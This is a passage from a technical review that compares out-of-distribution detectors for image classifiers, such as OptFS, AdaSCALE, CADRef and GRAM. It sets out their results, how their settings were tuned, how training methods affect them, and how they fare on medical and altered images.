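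The picture in the earlier example has features 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. When p leaves the top three features in s₂, the factor is e^1.5 ≈ 4.48. If disturbing the picture changed its largest features a lot, a lower p might leave the top four, and the factor would drop to e^1.25 ≈ 3.49. This would reduce the energy score, making the detector more likely to flag the picture.

Regmi's abstract reports that AdaSCALE outperforms OptFS by 14.94% on near-OOD and 21.67% on far-OOD datasets in FPR95. These are relative reductions:

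| Outliers | FPR95 of OptFS | FPR95 of AdaSCALE | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | 71.91% | 61.17% | 10.7 | 14.94% |
| Far-OOD | 38.25% | 29.96% | 8.3 | 21.67% |

The first row also uses a version of AdaSCALE that scales the features, while the second uses one that scales the logits, although the difference between the versions is small. Ling and colleagues report their gains in points, so the percentages in the two abstracts are not comparable.

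AdaSCALE is not an ID-only detector, because Regmi chose five of its settings with OpenOOD's automatic search, which uses outliers. Regmi chose these once, on a ResNet-50, and then tuned the two percentile limits separately for each network. Regmi stresses that AdaSCALE needs very few ID images, and ten were nearly as good as 5,000, but those images are used only to compute F.

Regmi's values for the percentile limit p_max range from 85 to 99 across the ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50, raising p_max from 85 to 95 increased the near-OOD FPR95 from 59.0% to 78.8%, above the 69.7% for OptFS. A user without outliers to tune on could therefore lose the whole advantage over OptFS by using a limit chosen for a different network.

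The outliers used for tuning may also have favored far-OOD detection over near-OOD detection. With p_min at 75 instead of the chosen 80, ResNet-50 would have gained 2.7 points of AUROC on near-OOD images and lost 0.5 on far-OOD ones. Choosing 80 makes sense if the tuning outliers were the ones OpenOOD supplies for ImageNet, which come from a far-OOD collection.

Even so, tuning probably doesn't explain all of AdaSCALE's lead. When Regmi fixed p_min at 60 everywhere and tuned only p_max, the near-OOD AUROC was 79.7%, still almost six points above OptFS. AdaSCALE also runs the network a second time, which gives it information that no shaping rule has. The second run makes it take about 2.9 times as long as SCALE or OptFS, or 1.6 times if it disturbs random pixels.

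On ViT-B-16, where OptFS is strongest, the extra information made little difference. AdaSCALE's AUROC was 0.4 points higher than OptFS's on near-OOD images and 0.5 points lower on far-OOD images.

### CADRef, a competitor fitted on the same data

CADRef compares an input's features with the average features of its predicted class. Ling and colleagues first run the training images through the network, group them by predicted class and average the features in each group. For a new input with features z and predicted class k, whose average is m_k, the relative error is

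‖z − m_k‖₁/‖z‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. A simpler version, CARef, uses the negative of this error as its score. CADRef splits the error in two. The positive part, E_p, comes from features whose deviation raises the winning logit, and the negative part, E_n, from those whose deviation lowers it. The score is

−(E_p/S + E_n/S̄),

where S is the input's energy score and S̄ the average energy score of the training images.

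The Denison barb from the first example has features (3, 1), and the weights for its predicted class, electric ray, are (1, 2). If electric rays have average features (2, 3), the barb deviates by +1 and −2. The first deviation raises the logit and the second lowers it, so E_p = 1/4 and E_n = 2/4. With an energy score of S = 5.07 and S̄ = 10, the detector's score is −(0.049 + 0.050) ≈ −0.099. An input with the same errors but an energy score of 10.07 would get about −0.075, so the detector would be less likely to flag it as out-of-distribution.

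CADRef computes all its averages from ID training images without using their labels, as OptFS does, and its formula has no hyperparameters to tune. It still had a higher AUROC than OptFS on all seven networks, by an average of 3.3 points, or 1.7 excluding MaxViT-T.

Outliers did influence the design, because Ling and colleagues arrived at the split and the scaling by studying how a DenseNet-201 scored images from SUN, one of their test datasets. But this seems to have mattered little. CARef, which uses neither the split nor the scaling, averaged 87.7%, only half a point less than CADRef and 2.8 points more than OptFS. CARef beat OptFS on five of the seven networks and lost on RegNetX-8GF and DenseNet-201.

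This is the strongest evidence so far that more can be learned from ID samples than OptFS captures. OptFS reduces these samples to 100 numbers shared by all features, whereas CARef keeps an average for every feature in every class, or about two million numbers for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The evidence comes from the method's designers and still needs independent confirmation.

### Small datasets and the settings of ReAct

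Regmi's CIFAR results for OptFS are worse than those of Zhao and colleagues, who introduced it. OptFS had a lower AUROC than the plain energy score on near-OOD and far-OOD images for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaged over two convolutional networks with three trained copies of each. The largest gap was on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, where OptFS scored 73.0% and the energy score 81.1%. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the drop on CIFAR-10 came almost entirely from a small MLP-Mixer, but Regmi also found a drop with convolutional networks.

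Ling and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where OptFS improved on the energy score by 1.3 points. Both studies used a DenseNet-101 and three of the same outlier datasets. The table gives AUROC.

| Outliers | Energy, Ling | OptFS, Ling | ReAct, Ling | Energy, Regmi | OptFS, Regmi | ReAct, Regmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 94.2% | 96.0% | 66.1% | 92.7% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Textures | 86.6% | 94.3% | 68.1% | 85.5% | 88.5% | 88.2% |
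| Places | 93.7% | 92.3% | 75.5% | 90.8% | 86.0% | 91.4% |

The papers report that OptFS helps on Textures and hurts on Places, but their results on SVHN conflict. Much of the difference between their averages comes from the other datasets. In Regmi's tests, OptFS did worst on near-OOD datasets for CIFAR-10, and Ling and colleagues included none.

The figures for ReAct differ far more. Ling and colleagues report an average of 76.1%, close to Zhao and colleagues' figure and far below the one in *DICE*. They used the network weights that DICE's designers had published, so a different network cannot explain the gap. This result and Regmi's normal-looking figures for ReAct make a badly chosen clipping limit a more likely explanation. The agreement between Ling and Zhao does not necessarily confirm the low figure, since later authors often reuse earlier authors' code and settings.

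In Regmi's comparison, ReAct had a higher AUROC than OptFS on near-OOD and far-OOD images for both CIFAR datasets.

### One architecture, 56 ways of training it

Comparisons between architectures usually vary the training method too, because newer networks come with newer training recipes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) kept the architecture fixed, testing 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. The eight outlier datasets ranged from SSB-hard to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

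The training methods had a large effect, as these examples show. The AUROC is the average over all detectors and outlier datasets.

| Training method | Classification accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.90% | 88.90% |
| Strong adversarial training | 62.86% | 79.85% |
| AugMix (blends altered copies of an image) | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.62% | 79.65% |
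| TorchVision 2 (a recent recipe combining several techniques) | 80.92% | 74.33% |

Detection improves as accuracy rises to the level of ordinary training, then tends to get worse as accuracy rises further. This decline is weak across the whole collection, with a rank correlation of −0.08, but some of the most accurate networks detect outliers very badly. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to techniques such as MixUp and CutMix, which compress the features and narrow the range of the maximum logit, so ID images and outliers overlap more.

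They also found that the kind of outlier accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of detector on its own for 7%. The pairing of detector and training method accounted for 21%, or 33% without the near-OOD datasets, on which all detectors perform poorly. A ranking of detectors on one trained network is therefore a rather poor guide to their ranking on another, even if the architecture is the same.

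SCALE had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, but its results varied widely. ReAct, ASH and SCALE all performed best, or nearly best, on the original ResNet-50, the kind of network their designers had used to develop them. GRAM, which compares statistics of features in several layers with those of the training data, came second with an average rank of 6.5. Its AUROC fell by an average of only 1.7 points relative to the original network.

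Detectors with tunable settings had an advantage in these ranks. Krumpl and colleagues describe all 21 detectors as needing no outlier samples, yet they tuned eight of them, separately for every network, on a validation set containing both ID images and outliers. The eight were ODIN, GEN, KNN, ASH, ReAct, DICE, SCALE and fDBD, a detector based on distances to the boundaries between classes. The other 13, which include the three basic scores, the Mahalanobis distance, ViM and GRAM, had no settings to tune and were fitted on ID data at most. GRAM therefore came close to SCALE without being tuned on outliers. Krumpl and colleagues had also designed one of the 13, ATS, but it was not among the leaders.

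A stable detector may be less useful when the classifier makes mistakes on known classes. The maximum softmax probability separated outliers from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. GRAM's AUROC was 89.7% in both cases. In the river survey, the maximum softmax probability would flag many known fish that the classifier gets wrong, which may be welcome, while GRAM would accept most of them.

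OptFS was not among the 21 detectors. Because its formula adapts to each network's features and weights, it might cope better with new training methods than detectors with borrowed settings do. The only direct evidence comes from mild changes in training. Regmi tested OptFS on a ResNet-50 with weak adversarial training, where its AUROC was 73.5% on near-OOD and 93.4% on far-OOD images, compared with 71.0% and 93.9% after ordinary training. But weak adversarial training hardly affected the average detector in Krumpl and colleagues' study either. A test on networks trained with CutMix or the TorchVision 2 recipe would be much more informative.

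### Medical images and altered images

ImageNet rankings may carry over even less well to images of other subjects. *OpenMIBOOD* compares 24 post-hoc detectors on three medical tasks and concludes that choosing detectors that lead natural-image benchmarks is likely to give suboptimal results. The paper introduces a benchmark but no detector, so its authors had no method of their own to favour. However, they supplied outliers for tuning, so the comparison does not show how the detectors would rank if only ID data were available.

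The tasks differ from ImageNet in their number of classes as well as their subject. One classifier sorts small crops of tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and everything else. Another identifies surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and the third separates brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. A network trained to distinguish only two or three classes may learn fewer of the features that would reveal an outlier. This could partly explain why the rankings change, but the benchmark does not isolate the effect.

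*OpenMIBOOD* also counts some images as OOD that OpenOOD's definition excludes. In its surgical videos, the ID frames contain no smoke, and detectors must distinguish them from frames in which smoke partly hides the same instruments. The paper argues that flagging such changes is useful because medical training data are often too scarce for a classifier to cope with them. It also counts CT scans of the same patients as near-OOD for a classifier trained on MRI, because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT.

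For ImageNet, Regmi tested the opposite requirement, that a detector should accept altered images of known classes. The test counts corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected pictures as ID, along with ordinary ImageNet images. The AUROC of OptFS, averaged over the eight networks, fell from 73.9% to 52.2% on near-OOD images and from 89.7% to 71.4% on far-OOD images. AdaSCALE did only slightly better, at 55.0% and 72.4%.

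All the shaping rules Regmi tested had this problem, so it does not depend on how their settings were chosen. Murky water could therefore affect any of them in the river survey.
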